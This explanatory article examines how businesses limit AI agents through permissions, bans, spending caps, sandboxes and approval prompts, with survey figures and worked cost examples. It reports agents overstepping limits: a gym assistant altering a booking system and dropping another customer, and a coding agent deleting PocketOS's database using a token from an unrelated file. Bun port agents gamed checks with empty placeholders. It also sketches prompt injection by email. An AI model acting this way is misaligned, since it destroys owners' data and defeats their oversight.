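# Limits on AI agents, their usefulness, and trust in delegated work

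## What it means to delegate work to an AI agent and to limit it

An AI agent is a language model (a program that generates text from patterns in human writing) that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as email, databases or a command line. An agent sends a customer a reply itself, and may first look up an order and pay out money, whereas a chatbot only drafts the reply for someone to send. Businesses now connect agents to customer records, code and bank accounts, and each business must decide what its agents may do without asking. The owner, whom economists call the "principal", is the person or firm that the agent acts for and that bears the loss if it errs.

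### A refund, step by step

A small shop that sells crockery online might put an agent in charge of refunds and customer email. A customer writes that a $38 teapot arrived cracked. The software that runs the agent passes the message to the model with a list of tools for searching orders, issuing refunds and sending email. The model replies with a structured request, such as a search for orders under the customer's address. The software runs the search and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. It may check the date against the returns policy, ask for a photograph or issue the refund straight away.

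*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats each such request as the natural point of control. The model only writes requests, and the ordinary software that moves the money can refuse them.

A permission is access to a tool, record or action that the owner has granted to the agent. Here, the agent has access to the inbox, the order records and the refund function. Discretion is the range of actions the agent may choose among without asking. For the cracked teapot, those actions might be a full refund, a replacement or a partial credit. An agent can have permission to issue refunds but almost no discretion over their size.

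Deciding how much discretion to give an agent is also a problem of delegation, for which economists have a formal theory. The owner wants the agent's speed and its knowledge (it has read the forty overnight messages that she hasn't), but she can't watch every choice without losing the time she hoped to save, so she has to decide beforehand how much to leave open. With a human assistant, she could rely on the assistant's sense of what the shop can handle. Voloshin (2026), in *Stop treating AI agents like mind readers*, imagines a small jeweller who asks an agent to "increase visibility" and ends up committed to supplying large retailers with more stock than the workshop can make. Voloshin runs an AI-integration firm and the jeweller is hypothetical, but a similar case occurred in August 2026. Dynamic Business' *Six operational guardrails every business needs before handing tasks to AI agents*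 reports that an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed, and took another customer off a waiting list in the process. The assistant completed its task but could not undo the other customer's removal.

### The kinds of limit

The shop's owner has at least six ways to limit the agent. They differ in who or what applies them, and in when.

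| Limit | In the shop | Who or what applies it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | "Do not refund orders older than 60 days" | The model itself | As it chooses each step |
| Prohibition enforced by software | No refund to any card except the one that paid | Software outside the model, which the owner or a supplier sets up | After the model requests the refund, before money moves |
| Spending cap | $50 per refund, $300 a day | The payment software, which keeps a running total | Before each refund |
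| Sandbox (a closed-off workspace) | A copy of the order records, with no route to the bank or the live inbox | The computer system on which the agent runs | Throughout the task |
| Approval prompt | The owner taps yes or no on a refund above $50 | A person | Before one action, while the agent waits |
| Review afterwards | The owner reads the week's refunds on Friday | A person, sometimes with software that flags oddities | After the money has gone |

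A written instruction takes almost no effort to add and can express things that no software could check, such as "be generous with regulars", but it is weak because only the model applies it. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Zorz (2026) contrasts such built-in guardrails with an allow-list, a short list of the systems, data and actions an agent may touch. Software outside the agent enforces the list, so it holds even when the agent misbehaves. Relying on instructions alone is especially risky for the refund agent because strangers write much of what it reads. A customer's email can include the sentence "the owner has already approved $400", and the model may treat it as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and Surapani and colleagues illustrate it with an email inbox.

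A prohibition is a rule naming an action the agent must never take, whatever the task. The owner can write a prohibition into the agent's instructions, where nothing guarantees that the model will obey it, or have software outside the model apply it, which makes it an enforced limit. To plan, she needs a known limit, which is one she can state in advance and has reason to expect will hold. Enforcement is one good reason to expect that. A long record of the model obeying a written rule might be another, though a weaker one if nobody tried to trick the model during that time.

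Enforced limits also have drawbacks, because software can check only what it can measure. It can compare two card numbers but cannot tell whether the teapot was cracked. If the customer's card has expired since the purchase, the rule in the table blocks a refund that the shop owes. This is a false denial, meaning that a limit blocks an action that legitimate work requires.

Spending caps are easy to get wrong. Forty refunds of $45 in one night would each pass a $50 limit but together cost $1,800, so the shop also needs a daily limit. In a larger firm with several agents and payment systems, nobody may be tracking the total. Surapani and colleagues name limiting the combined effect of separately permitted actions as one of the two main unsolved problems in controlling agents.

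The sandbox protects the shop best and, for this particular job, delivers least. The agent can work through last month's complaints inside it and the owner can see what it would have paid, but no customer gets money back until something leaves the sandbox. (A coding agent loses much less from the same arrangement, since its product is a file that someone can inspect before using it.)

An approval prompt asks a person to confirm one action before the agent takes it. In May 2026 the cyber-security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on agents. According to Dynamic Business' *Letting AI act for you?*, the agencies want the people who run a system, not the agent, to decide when an action needs approval. The article's rule of thumb for small firms, based on the guidance, is that a person confirms anything the firm could not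 easily reverse, including paying out money, deleting records and writing to customers. The rule is sensible, but it covers nearly everything the refund agent does. An owner who followed it strictly would spend her mornings confirming refunds, and after a few weeks might confirm them without reading them. The time people spend approving, checking and correcting an agent's work is the supervision cost, and it reduces what the agent saves.

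Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards doesn't delay the work, but it can't prevent a mistake the first time it happens. It suits losses that the shop can absorb, such as an unwarranted $12 refund, and it helps the owner write her next rule. It would not have helped the person who lost a place on the gym's waiting list.

### Least privilege

Little of this is new. Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principles for shared computers in 1975, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which gives people a chance to exercise judgement. The approval prompt descends from it. The glossary also defines "confinement", which lets a borrowed program use data without being able to release it, much as a sandbox does. They also discuss "compromise recording", a reliable record that something has gone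 wrong, but doubt that it can replace prevention, because a clever attacker can undo the record as well.

The best known of their eight design principles is least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error, so the principle applies even when nobody is malicious. They illustrate divided authority with an airline, where a reservation clerk may make and cancel bookings but may not print a flight's passenger list, so that a police request for the list reaches the right level of management. Under least privilege, the crockery shop's agent can use the order records, one inbox and the refund function, but it cannot access payroll or supplier contracts or change prices. The five agencies' example of a breach of the principle is an email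 assistant that can write to any inbox. Voloshin puts the principle as an "intern test". An intern asked by the jeweller to summarise trends does not need the master client list.

Under a companion principle, "fail-safe defaults", Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to start from no access and list what they permit, instead of starting from full access and listing what they exclude. They reason that an oversight in a list of permissions tends to cause a false denial, which is annoying but visible, while an oversight in a list of prohibitions leaves a hole that normal use may never reveal. If the owner forgets to grant the agent the tool that prints return labels, the first return fails and she hears about it that day. If she gives the agent everything and forgets to prohibit gift vouchers, she finds out when people start redeeming them.

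That is a reason to treat prohibitions as a supplement to narrow permissions, but it does not settle how narrow the permissions should be. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and applying their phrase "necessary to complete the job" requires someone to know what the job needs. Someone usually does when a program has fixed steps, but an agent works out its steps as it goes. The shop owner may not learn that a decent answer to a complaint requires the courier's tracking page until the agent has failed without it.

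### How much firms delegate in late 2026

Large organisations are giving AI authority faster than they are defining it. In October 2026 Illumio, which sells software for containing break-ins, released a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. Seventy per cent said that AI in their organisation now makes decisions or takes actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. A firm that dropped one approval step counts the same as one that dropped them all, so the figure doesn't show that 70% of organisations have given up sign-off. Zorz reports that 84% said they could see how AI systems reach their data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The other half can review only an incomplete record afterwards. About a quarter had seen AI trigger an action that nobody authorised.

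Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, reports from the same survey that 69% agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat, but only 25% named explicitly defined permitted actions among their two main controls. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara explained the gap to Zorz by saying that it is hard to decide what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that "no one wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful". Illumio profits if firms buy more containment, so its reading of the numbers calls for some caution, but Nandakumara concedes to the other side that customers believe limits will have drawbacks.

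Other surveys from the same year had similar findings. Netskope (2026), also a security vendor, found AI tools in 73% of the organisations it surveyed and real-time enforcement of policy in 7%. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a poll by the research firm Vanson Bourne of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Between 54% and 59%, depending on the type of AI, said that their systems either work within set rules without routine checks by a person or complete a process without a person's approval. These managers were describing their own teams, and the types of AI include chatbots and prediction software as well as agents. In the same poll, 87% wanted faster authorisation of AI projects, and nine in ten of those also wanted more effective approval and control, so most of the managers apparently think they can have both.

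Small firms are in a different position, and the crockery shop would be an early adopter among them. The Australian government's National AI Centre commissions a monthly survey of at least 400 small and medium businesses. *AI adoption insights* (Leaver, 2026) puts the share with any AI adoption at 43% for December 2025 to February 2026 and describes agents as "largely untapped". In retail, the share using AI is only 22%, according to a National Australia Bank release in Marine Business News. About 65% of non-adopters in the National AI Centre's survey said they distrusted AI decision-making or strongly preferred to keep human control. That figure may overstate demand for firm limits, because an owner who wants to decide refunds herself may not care how good the cap is. Limits also don't address the objection, raised by 54% of non-adopters, that AI is not relevant to their business.

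It is less clear what firms gain from agents than what they delegate to them. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Eighty per cent said that AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% said it had contributed to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes. That 37% was about the same as a year earlier, although the share of large organisations scaling up agents had risen from 27% to 40%. Among smaller organisations it stayed at 22%. The cost of supervision could explain part of the gap between personal and company-level gains, but the figures cover every kind of AI and cannot confirm this. The 6% of respondents who reported the largest company-level gains were more likely than others to have determined when a human must check the output. But there were only 92 of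 them, and they also spent more and redesigned their workflows more often, so the checking may have had little to do with their results.

None of these surveys distinguishes between limits that stop an agent from doing useful work and limits that allow a firm to delegate that work, and in the shop a single rule can do both. A customer with an $80 claim writes at midnight. The agent could settle it in a minute, but the cap is $50, so the claim waits until the owner wakes up. But without the cap, she might never have connected the payment account, and the agent would still be drafting replies for her to send.

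## The case that known prohibitions make delegation workable

The shop owner who connects her payment account only because a cap protects it is acting on an argument that some sellers of agents make in general terms. *Hard Bans > Guidelines* (Koby, 2026) puts it most bluntly. It calls hard bans "what makes trust possible", because an owner who knows exactly what an agent cannot do can hand over real work without constantly checking it. Max Koby runs VeloXP, which supplies small businesses with a team of ten agents, so he has an obvious interest in persuading owners that agents are safe to use. His post states the argument clearly but is not evidence for it.

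### From a ban to an unchecked task

If an owner cannot say what her agent will never do, any of its actions might be disastrous, so she has to check them all. Checking uses up the time that the agent was supposed to save. A prohibition that holds rules out the worst actions, so she can state the largest loss she might face. If she can accept that loss, she can stop checking each task and treat occasional mistakes as a normal part of doing business.

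Economists have made a broader case that checking delegated work cancels out the saving. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result falls much less because it depends on human time. They point out that the first widely adopted AI products produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can verify in seconds. A refund takes longer to check properly because the shop's owner has to read the complaint, look at the photograph and find the order, which is most of the work of deciding it herself. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly argues that monitoring high-consequence tasks can cost so much that a human delegate is cheaper. These are theoretical arguments, and neither work measures how long owners spend checking.

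OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, defines an agent's "effective blast radius" as the harm still possible with enforced controls in place. Its "maximum completed effect" is the most serious result the agent can produce before someone or something else has to approve the next step. In the guide's example, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and renews it. The supplier and the amount may both be within the rules, but the renewal commits the company to a contract. A spending cap limits the payment but not the legal commitment, so an owner who wants to know the worst case has to ask which kinds of loss her limit covers.

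### Choosing the bans

Koby advises owners to define what an agent cannot do before defining what it can. For each agent, the owner imagines the worst thing it could do if it misunderstood the situation or pursued its goal too hard. Koby calls this mapping the damage surface. The owner then separates reversible actions from irreversible ones. Deploying code, sending emails, publishing posts and making financial commitments are either banned or require approval, while drafts, internal analysis and scheduled tasks get looser rules. At VeloXP, the sales agent may not promise a discount without human approval, and the engineering agent may deploy code to a test system but not to the live one.

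A small software firm's loss of its database shows why irreversible actions deserve attention. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes how, on 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which serves car-rental companies. Jeremy Crane, the founder, had given the agent a routine task in a staging environment, a separate area for testing. The agent ran into a mismatch in its login details, chose to fix it by deleting a storage volume, and searched an unrelated file for the access token it needed. Thirty hours later, Crane was still restoring service. If the storage provider's software had refused deletions by agents, the task would have been left unfinished, but the database would have survived.

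That protection depends on where the ban is implemented. Koby argues that a model told to "try to avoid" financial projections will make one when a user presses for it, and that bans therefore belong in the system's architecture. But his account leaves it unclear whether VeloXP's own method meets that standard. The company stores its bans in a database, and a program inserts them before every interaction. The agent may be unable to edit a stored rule, but if the rule reaches the model as text, it is only a written instruction. A locked gate in front of the live system is an enforced limit, but a rule that the finance agent must never present a projection as fact probably isn't. Koby reports zero boundary violations but doesn't give the number of tasks, so his figure isn't enough to establish whether the bans hold.

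A list of bans also leaves the gaps that Saltzer and Schroeder warned of. The person whose assistant took another gym customer off a waiting list would probably not have thought to forbid it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, classes the incident as "specification gaming", in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves the objective but conflicts with what the user intended. Mapping the damage surface helps with disasters an owner can foresee, but she still needs narrow permissions for the others.

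People who draw Koby's line between reversible and irreversible actions also use trials, which supply some of the trust that Koby credits to bans. Sacra's *Operations at Whop on using Claude to ship product & automate ops* interviews an operations employee at Whop, an online marketplace, who uses agents but doesn't sell them and draws a similar line. Internal summaries and trackers run by themselves, but a person stays involved in emails to partners and in anything that touches money, security or compliance. The employee is now "a hundred percent hands off" with one daily spreadsheet, but only after a week's trial and a manual comparison with the messages that the agent should have captured. VeloXP's own setup guide likewise tells customers to have a person review every significant output from day 14 to day 30.

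### The same guarantee by way of permissions

Others reach Koby's conclusion without starting from a list of bans. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including academics, officials and staff of AI developers, produced guidance on AI safety research after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. In its companion volume on agents, they argue that trustworthy delegation requires a guarantee that the agent's actions will stay within an appropriate scope and that authorised people can constrain that scope when needed. They propose to achieve this by extending least privilege, so that an agent's permissions change with the task instead of being set once by the owner, and any wider access requires explicit authorisation. They describe their findings as exploratory, and their reasoning concerns security more than the owner's time. But they report that uncertainty about whether agents are reliable,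 secure and trustworthy has become a barrier to adoption, which is close to what Koby tells his customers.

Voloshin, who proposed the intern test, comes closer to the economic argument. He warns of exhausted workers supervising unpredictable software. In his example, someone asks an AI for a four-function calculator and gets an app with a login page and a leaderboard. When asked to remove the extras, the AI may delete the subtraction function too. Each correction takes time, and he says that even experienced engineers mistake repeated attempts for progress. He first advises firms to compare the cost of setup, use and maintenance with the value of the result before buying anything. He also tells them to use traditional software for any process that fits on a flowchart and to keep AI for work that needs interpretation. He too sells AI integration, though this advice would sometimes lose him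 a sale. In his view, boundaries make AI useful, but for fewer jobs than many firms have in mind.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) makes an academic version of the argument. It observes that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of each action, and proposes a "delegation envelope" for agents. An action falls inside the envelope if it passes four tests, which concern its meaning, the evidence for it, the procedure and the institution's authority. The agent acts alone inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and refers the matter to someone or does nothing outside it. When software can only estimate whether an action passes, more severe actions require more confidence. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes the aim as "maximum safely delegable economic action, not maximum machine discretion".

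The Australian Signals Directorate is more cautious than any of them. It tells organisations to enforce strict privilege controls and also to limit agents to low-risk tasks, so in its view good limits are not yet enough to justify giving agents risky work.

### A worked example of a rare, large loss

In this invented example, a firm's agent does 1,000 tasks a month, and each saves $10 of staff time. On each task there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the agent does something that costs the firm $200,000.

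With no limits and no checking, the agent saves $10,000 a month. The expected loss is $200,000 ÷ 10,000 = $20 per task, or $20,000 a month, which leaves the firm with an expected net loss of $10,000. If a person checks every task at $6 each and never misses an error, the disasters stop and the firm keeps $10,000 − $6,000 = $4,000. If the firm instead bans a class of actions, suppose the ban blocks 10% of the tasks, all of them legitimate, and cuts the worst loss on the rest from $200,000 to $1,000. The remaining 900 tasks save $9,000, the expected loss on them is 900 × $1,000 ÷ 10,000 = $90, and the firm keeps $8,910 without checking anything.

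The ranking depends on the chance of disaster, which the firm has to guess.

| Chance of disaster per task | No limit, no checking | Every task checked | Ban, no checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | −$190,000 | $4,000 | $8,100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −$10,000 | $4,000 | $8,910 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $8,991 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $9,800 | $4,000 | $8,999 |

If *p* is the chance of disaster, the agent does equally well with or without the ban when 10,000 − 200,000,000*p* = 9,000 − 900,000*p*, which gives *p* = 1/199,100. Below about 1 in 199,000, the ban costs more in blocked work than it saves in avoided losses. Above 1 in 180, even $1,000 losses are frequent enough that checking every task is better.

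Two features of the example favour the ban. First, checking is expensive relative to the task. If it cost less than $1.09 instead of $6, full checking would beat the ban at the original odds. Second, the $1,000 limit applies to each task. One mistake repeated on all 900 tasks would cost $900,000, so the limit, like the shop's cap on single refunds, also needs a cap on the total.

Comparing expected values can understate the case for a ban. It treats a $200,000 loss as 200 times as bad as a $1,000 loss, but the larger loss might close a small firm. An owner in that position could sensibly keep the ban even if she knew the chance of the larger loss was 1 in 500,000, and regard the $1,000 of blocked work as an insurance premium.

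### Less harm and less checking

Koby's argument conflates the claim that limits reduce harm with the claim that knowing about the limits changes what the owner does. The first can be true without the second. If the agent's supplier builds in the same ban but never mentions it, the owner still checks every task. There are now 900 tasks, so she keeps $9,000 − $5,400 = $3,600. That is $400 less than before, because her checking had already prevented the disasters and the ban's only effect is to block work. She gains when she learns of the ban, has good reason to believe it and stops checking, which raises what she keeps from $3,600 to $8,910.

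If an owner never checked anything, however, the ban improves her expected result by $18,910 a month, whether or not she has heard of it.

Trusting a limit that doesn't work can also do damage. If the owner stops checking because she trusts a ban that blocks the same 10% of tasks but fails to prevent the $200,000 loss, her expected result falls from $4,000 to minus $9,000. So the second claim is worth money only where the first is true.

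*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a formal model that suggests why a smaller possible loss should lead to less checking. In the model, a worker decides whether to hand a task to AI and how hard to check the output. The benefit of checking depends on how often the AI errs, how likely the worker is to notice, and how much a corrected error is worth. The worth of a correction includes the loss avoided, so a limit that reduces the possible loss also reduces the benefit of checking. With the paper's default values, and a worker who scores 1 for checking skill and 0.5 for speed on its scales, cutting the loss from a failed task from 6 to 0 lowers the best level of checking from about 0.68 to 0.28, where 1 is the maximum. Some checking remains worthwhile because a correct result still has value. Likewise, a shop owner who bans an AI agent from issuing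 large refunds still has reason to check that small refunds go to the right people.

In the same model, workers delegate either everything or nothing, so a slight change in circumstances can switch a worker from one to the other. A known limit might therefore completely change one owner's decision without affecting another's. Huang and colleagues also warn that employees who bear little of the firm's loss may check less than the firm would want. These results describe rational workers in a model, and only experiments can show whether real people respond to known limits this way.

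When step-by-step supervision stops, some of the work moves elsewhere. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that someone still has to settle the agent's authority beforehand, keep enough evidence during the task to notice trouble, and validate and repair the results afterwards. The worked example leaves out the cost of this work. At the original odds, the ban is worth $4,910 a month more than full checking, so the firm could spend nearly that much on writing, testing and reviewing its limits and still come out ahead.

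### When the owner cannot estimate the chance

An owner who knew that the chance of disaster was 1 in 100,000 would not check at all. She would make $8,000 a month from the unrestricted agent, and the ban would add $991. An owner who has no idea of the chance, and can't risk $200,000, has to check everything and makes $4,000. For her the same ban adds $4,991, because she no longer needs to know the chance. If the ban turns out to be too cautious, she loses at most $1,000 a month in blocked work.

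She is unlikely to acquire that knowledge from experience. If the chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000 per task, an unrestricted agent has a 74% chance of getting through its first three months without one, and it will look like a great success throughout. A statistical rule of thumb says that after *n* trials without a failure, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in *n*, at 95% confidence. The firm would therefore need 60,000 tasks without a disaster, or five years of work, to be 95% confident that the chance is below 1 in 20,000, where the unrestricted agent breaks even. Showing that it is below 1 in 199,100 would take almost fifty years, and the supplier will have replaced the model many times by then.

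To estimate the probability of rare events faster, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, alter a copy of a model so that it produces the event more often, then correct the count for the alteration. On some events with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as running the original model and waiting for the event to occur. They tested it on two small language models, and with one of them a typical margin of error for such events was a factor of about 16 either way. Around an estimate of 1 in 199,100, that margin would stretch from roughly 1 in 12,600, where the invented firm loses money without a ban, to 1 in 3 million, where the ban is a waste. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which a firm that rents its agent over the internet usually lacks. It holds the input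 fixed, so it does not cover the variety of messages that customers send.

*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an owner who cannot assign probabilities to the facts, and its results call for some care about what a fixed limit can do. In its model, an agent sees a fact *θ* between 0 and 1 that the owner cannot see. The owner wants an action equal to *θ*, the agent always prefers *θ* + *b*, and the owner's loss is the square of the distance between the action and *θ*. She chooses which actions to allow to minimize her largest possible loss. With a fixed set of allowed actions, the lowest maximum loss she can guarantee is the smaller of *b*² and 1/4. Allowing everything guarantees *b*², and allowing only the action 1/2 guarantees 1/4. No fixed limit between these extremes does better, because an agent that can still respond to the facts will, in some circumstances,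 miss *θ* by the full amount *b*.

Randomising the limits does help her in the model, though few shopkeepers will want to choose their refund policy at random. When *b* is 1/2, she can impose the action 1/4 one time in three and otherwise allow anything from 1/2 to 1, which lowers her worst expected loss from 1/4 to 3/16.

In the model, the agent is consistently biased in one direction by a known amount, so even full delegation has a modest worst case, and there is no catastrophe for a fixed limit to prevent. The worked example does include a catastrophe, the $200,000 loss, and a ban that reliably prevents it improves the worst case however unlikely the loss is. If the shop's agent is only a little too generous with every customer, a fixed cap on refunds is not guaranteed to improve the worst case.

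## The case that restrictions take away an agent's value

Even when a refund cap works as intended, a customer whose $80 claim exceeds it has to wait until morning. Few critics of limits want to remove them all. Their stronger argument is that each limit removes some of the judgement the owner is paying for, and that owners underestimate the loss because they never see the work a freer agent would have done.

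### Discretion as the point of delegating

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) list the usual reasons for delegating a task: the agent may be more capable than the owner, know more, or have time that costs less. But the agent's superior ability and knowledge are useless to the owner unless the agent can act on them. They conclude that successful delegation requires the agent to have enough discretion and to be aligned enough with the owner's goals to pursue them. They find this point in Max Weber (1922) and note that economic theory does not usually emphasise it.

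The crockery shop's owner uses an agent because she can't write down the right response to every complaint. If she could, ordinary software could follow her list. If a customer writes that the cracked teapot was a present for a wedding on Saturday, an agent that is free to choose might find a shop in the customer's town that stocks the teapot and arrange for the customer to collect one there, which no refund policy mentions.

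Korinek and Balwit add that the same freedom causes trouble when alignment fails. The owner may not know exactly what she wants, she may convey it badly, or the agent may turn a clear goal into the wrong actions. An effective ban protects her in all these cases because it doesn't depend on what the agent has understood. It also leaves the agent most of its discretion. For example, a rule against paying new bank accounts doesn't affect the wedding present. How much value a ban takes away depends on how often it forbids the best action, and many bans cover actions that the job never needs.

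### Good actions that nobody listed

Someone writing a ban has a disaster in mind and rarely thinks of the harmless actions the ban will also block. A rule against writing to retailers would have kept Voloshin's jeweller from promising too much stock, but it would also stop the agent from telling a retailer that a parcel is late. Saltzer and Schroeder expected people to notice such mistakes and complain. Critics of bans can answer that an agent that knows the rule may stop trying, so the log will contain no blocked requests and nobody will learn what useful work the rule prevented.

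Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the argument formally to the limits that suppliers train into their models. Suppose a model recommends the cautious option with probability *p* when the request is neutral. The supplier's training lets the model's behaviour move only a certain distance from that starting point, whatever instructions the firm using it writes. The model can favour the other option only if that distance is at least −½ ln(4*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.51 when *p* is 0.90, 1.61 when it is 0.99 and 2.76 when it is 0.999. The same limit applies to harmful and legitimate departures, so a supplier that tightens it to prevent harmful ones also prevents some legitimate ones. When Park compared an open model before and after this training, the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the circumstances justified a change.

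This is a good argument against general caution but a weaker one against a narrow prohibition. Payment software that compares two card numbers blocks one kind of refund without making the agent more cautious about anything else. Park also draws on the economics of incomplete contracts, which starts from the fact that nobody can list every contingency in advance. This supports the case for restrictions too. Park notes that because a firm can't write "be prudent" into an enforceable contract, it relies on rules about what people must not do and who reviews the exceptions.

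### The work of keeping limits current

Limits also need maintenance. Suppose the shop's agent handles ten kinds of task with eight tools, and the owner sets access separately for each pairing of task and tool. She has 80 settings to get right, and every new tool adds ten more.

For the invented firm in the previous section, the ban was worth $991 a month more than an unrestricted agent when the chance of disaster was 1 in 100,000 per task. If the people who maintain the limits cost $60 an hour, about 16.5 hours of upkeep a month would cancel that gain. At 1 in 10,000, where the alternative was to check every task, the ban's advantage of $4,910 a month would pay for nearly 82 hours.

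Defenders of bans can reply, mostly correctly, that a blanket prohibition needs far less attention than a grid of permissions because it applies to new tasks without changes. But someone still has to compare each new tool and credential with the existing bans, because either can open another route to a forbidden action. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database, for example, used an access token from an unrelated file.

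### Eleven days at Bun

The most impressive results from agents working without step-by-step approval come from software engineering. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the web's main programming language, outside a browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from Zig into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused problems in Bun. The work ran from 3 to 14 May 2026 and cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

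At the busiest times, about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once and together wrote up to 1,300 lines of code a minute. Nobody could approve steps at that speed. Sumner watched the process, read some of the output and, when something went wrong, had Claude change the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

The agents worked on a rented server, where they could edit a copy of the code, save changes and send them to a development branch separate from the main version. They had few restrictions at first. About two minutes into the full run, one agent set aside unsaved changes, another brought them back, and a third reset the files to an earlier state. Sumner then had the instructions forbid those commands and any other version-control command that did not save a specific file. He also banned the compiler and other slow commands. Later, some of Bun's own stress tests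 risked overloading the server. Sumner writes that this needed "stronger isolation than 'please'", so he had the operating system cap memory and processor use. The server still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

The ban on resetting files took away nothing that the port required, but the compiler ban did, because programmers normally compile their code to find mistakes. The agents wrote the whole first draft without compiling it and later had to clear about 16,000 compiler errors. Sumner evidently thought the ban was worth the extra work, since dozens of agents were sharing one machine.

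Agents also used their discretion to take a shortcut that no existing ban covered. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, they replaced some of the failing functions with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. The fix took little effort, but Sumner was watching closely enough to notice the problem.

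Two agents reviewed each change. They saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI coding, mentions this adversarial review when calling the port "extremely sophisticated". Bun also had a test suite with more than a million checks, written in a language that let it test both the old and new versions. Sumner merged the new code into the main version only after every test had passed on six platforms. The port still broke 19 things that had worked before, and the team has since fixed them all.

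Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so outside evidence is useful here. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, reported on 27 July that the new version still had no official release, and that open pull requests (proposed changes awaiting a decision) from Bun's coding bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. The agents were apparently proposing changes faster than anyone could decide on them. But the port was already in use, as Willison found the unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product.

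### GitHub's slower route

GitHub used agents to rewrite the software that runs its Copilot coding agent, moving it from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) argues that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that, by Toub's figures, the work took three and a half months, about $120,000 in model usage and roughly three weeks of his own time. He thinks a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

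In *Making the migration affordable*, Downie (2026) explains that each agent session had its own working copy of the code and its own branch, and that a single component took 15 sessions. These separate copies kept agents from overwriting one another's files without a rule forbidding it. Sumner had considered the same setup, but Bun's code was too large to copy 64 times on one server, so he had to rely on written instructions.

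GitHub's existing end-to-end tests ran throughout the migration, and engineers helped review the new code, which arrived in 128 pull requests. The team shipped 135 releases in that time and never had to switch everything over at once. But the pull requests must have averaged more than 6,000 lines each, too many to read closely, and Jovanović (2026) observes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that no human read all 800,000 lines.

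### Few limits or good checks

Neither project required approval of individual steps, but both had limits and checks. An earlier port helps show how much the approvals mattered. In February 2026 Willison quoted a developer of the Ladybird browser who had used agents to translate its JavaScript engine into Rust. The developer required the old and new versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output, but also steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. They ported about 25,000 lines in two weeks. Bun's agents ported more than 25 times as many lines a day.

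Good checks alone therefore don't explain Bun's speed, and critics of restrictions are right that constant human direction slows work down. The comparison exaggerates how much, since Sumner also had a newer model, dozens of agents and a large budget. It is also evidence only against approval prompts, not prohibitions, since Bun's agents had more prohibitions at the end than at the start. But it doesn't fully support Koby's view either, because the test suite probably did more than any list of bans to let Sumner stop checking each step.

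Few other jobs come with such a test suite. Engineer's Codex argues that rewrites suit agents because the old program serves as a specification, while developers of a new product have to work out what it should do by trial and error. The crockery shop can't run a million tests on a reply to an angry customer, and it can't withdraw the reply once the agent has sent it. But agents have also been used on large projects with no old program to copy. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes how three engineers used the company's Codex agent to build a product from an empty repository. In five months they merged roughly 1,500 pull requests and reached about a million lines of code, though a line count is a poor measure of a product's worth.

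At Microsoft, the engineers responsible for the .NET programming platform kept full ownership of everything they shipped. Over ten months, agents opened 878 pull requests in one of the platform's main repositories, and 535 were merged. Some of the other 343 may still have been waiting, but a team that accepted everything automatically would have merged a lot of work its engineers had not approved.

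Defenders of limits also dispute the critics' choice of comparison for a restricted agent. Sumner writes that the realistic alternative to porting Bun was "to do nothing" and keep fixing the same kinds of bug. Toub likewise credits agents with making "an entire category of project feasible". If an owner would start such a project only with limits such as a separate branch or a banned command, she should weigh the drawbacks of those limits against having no port at all. This argument fails if the limits slow the agent so much that she abandons the project anyway.

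### Falling behind competitors

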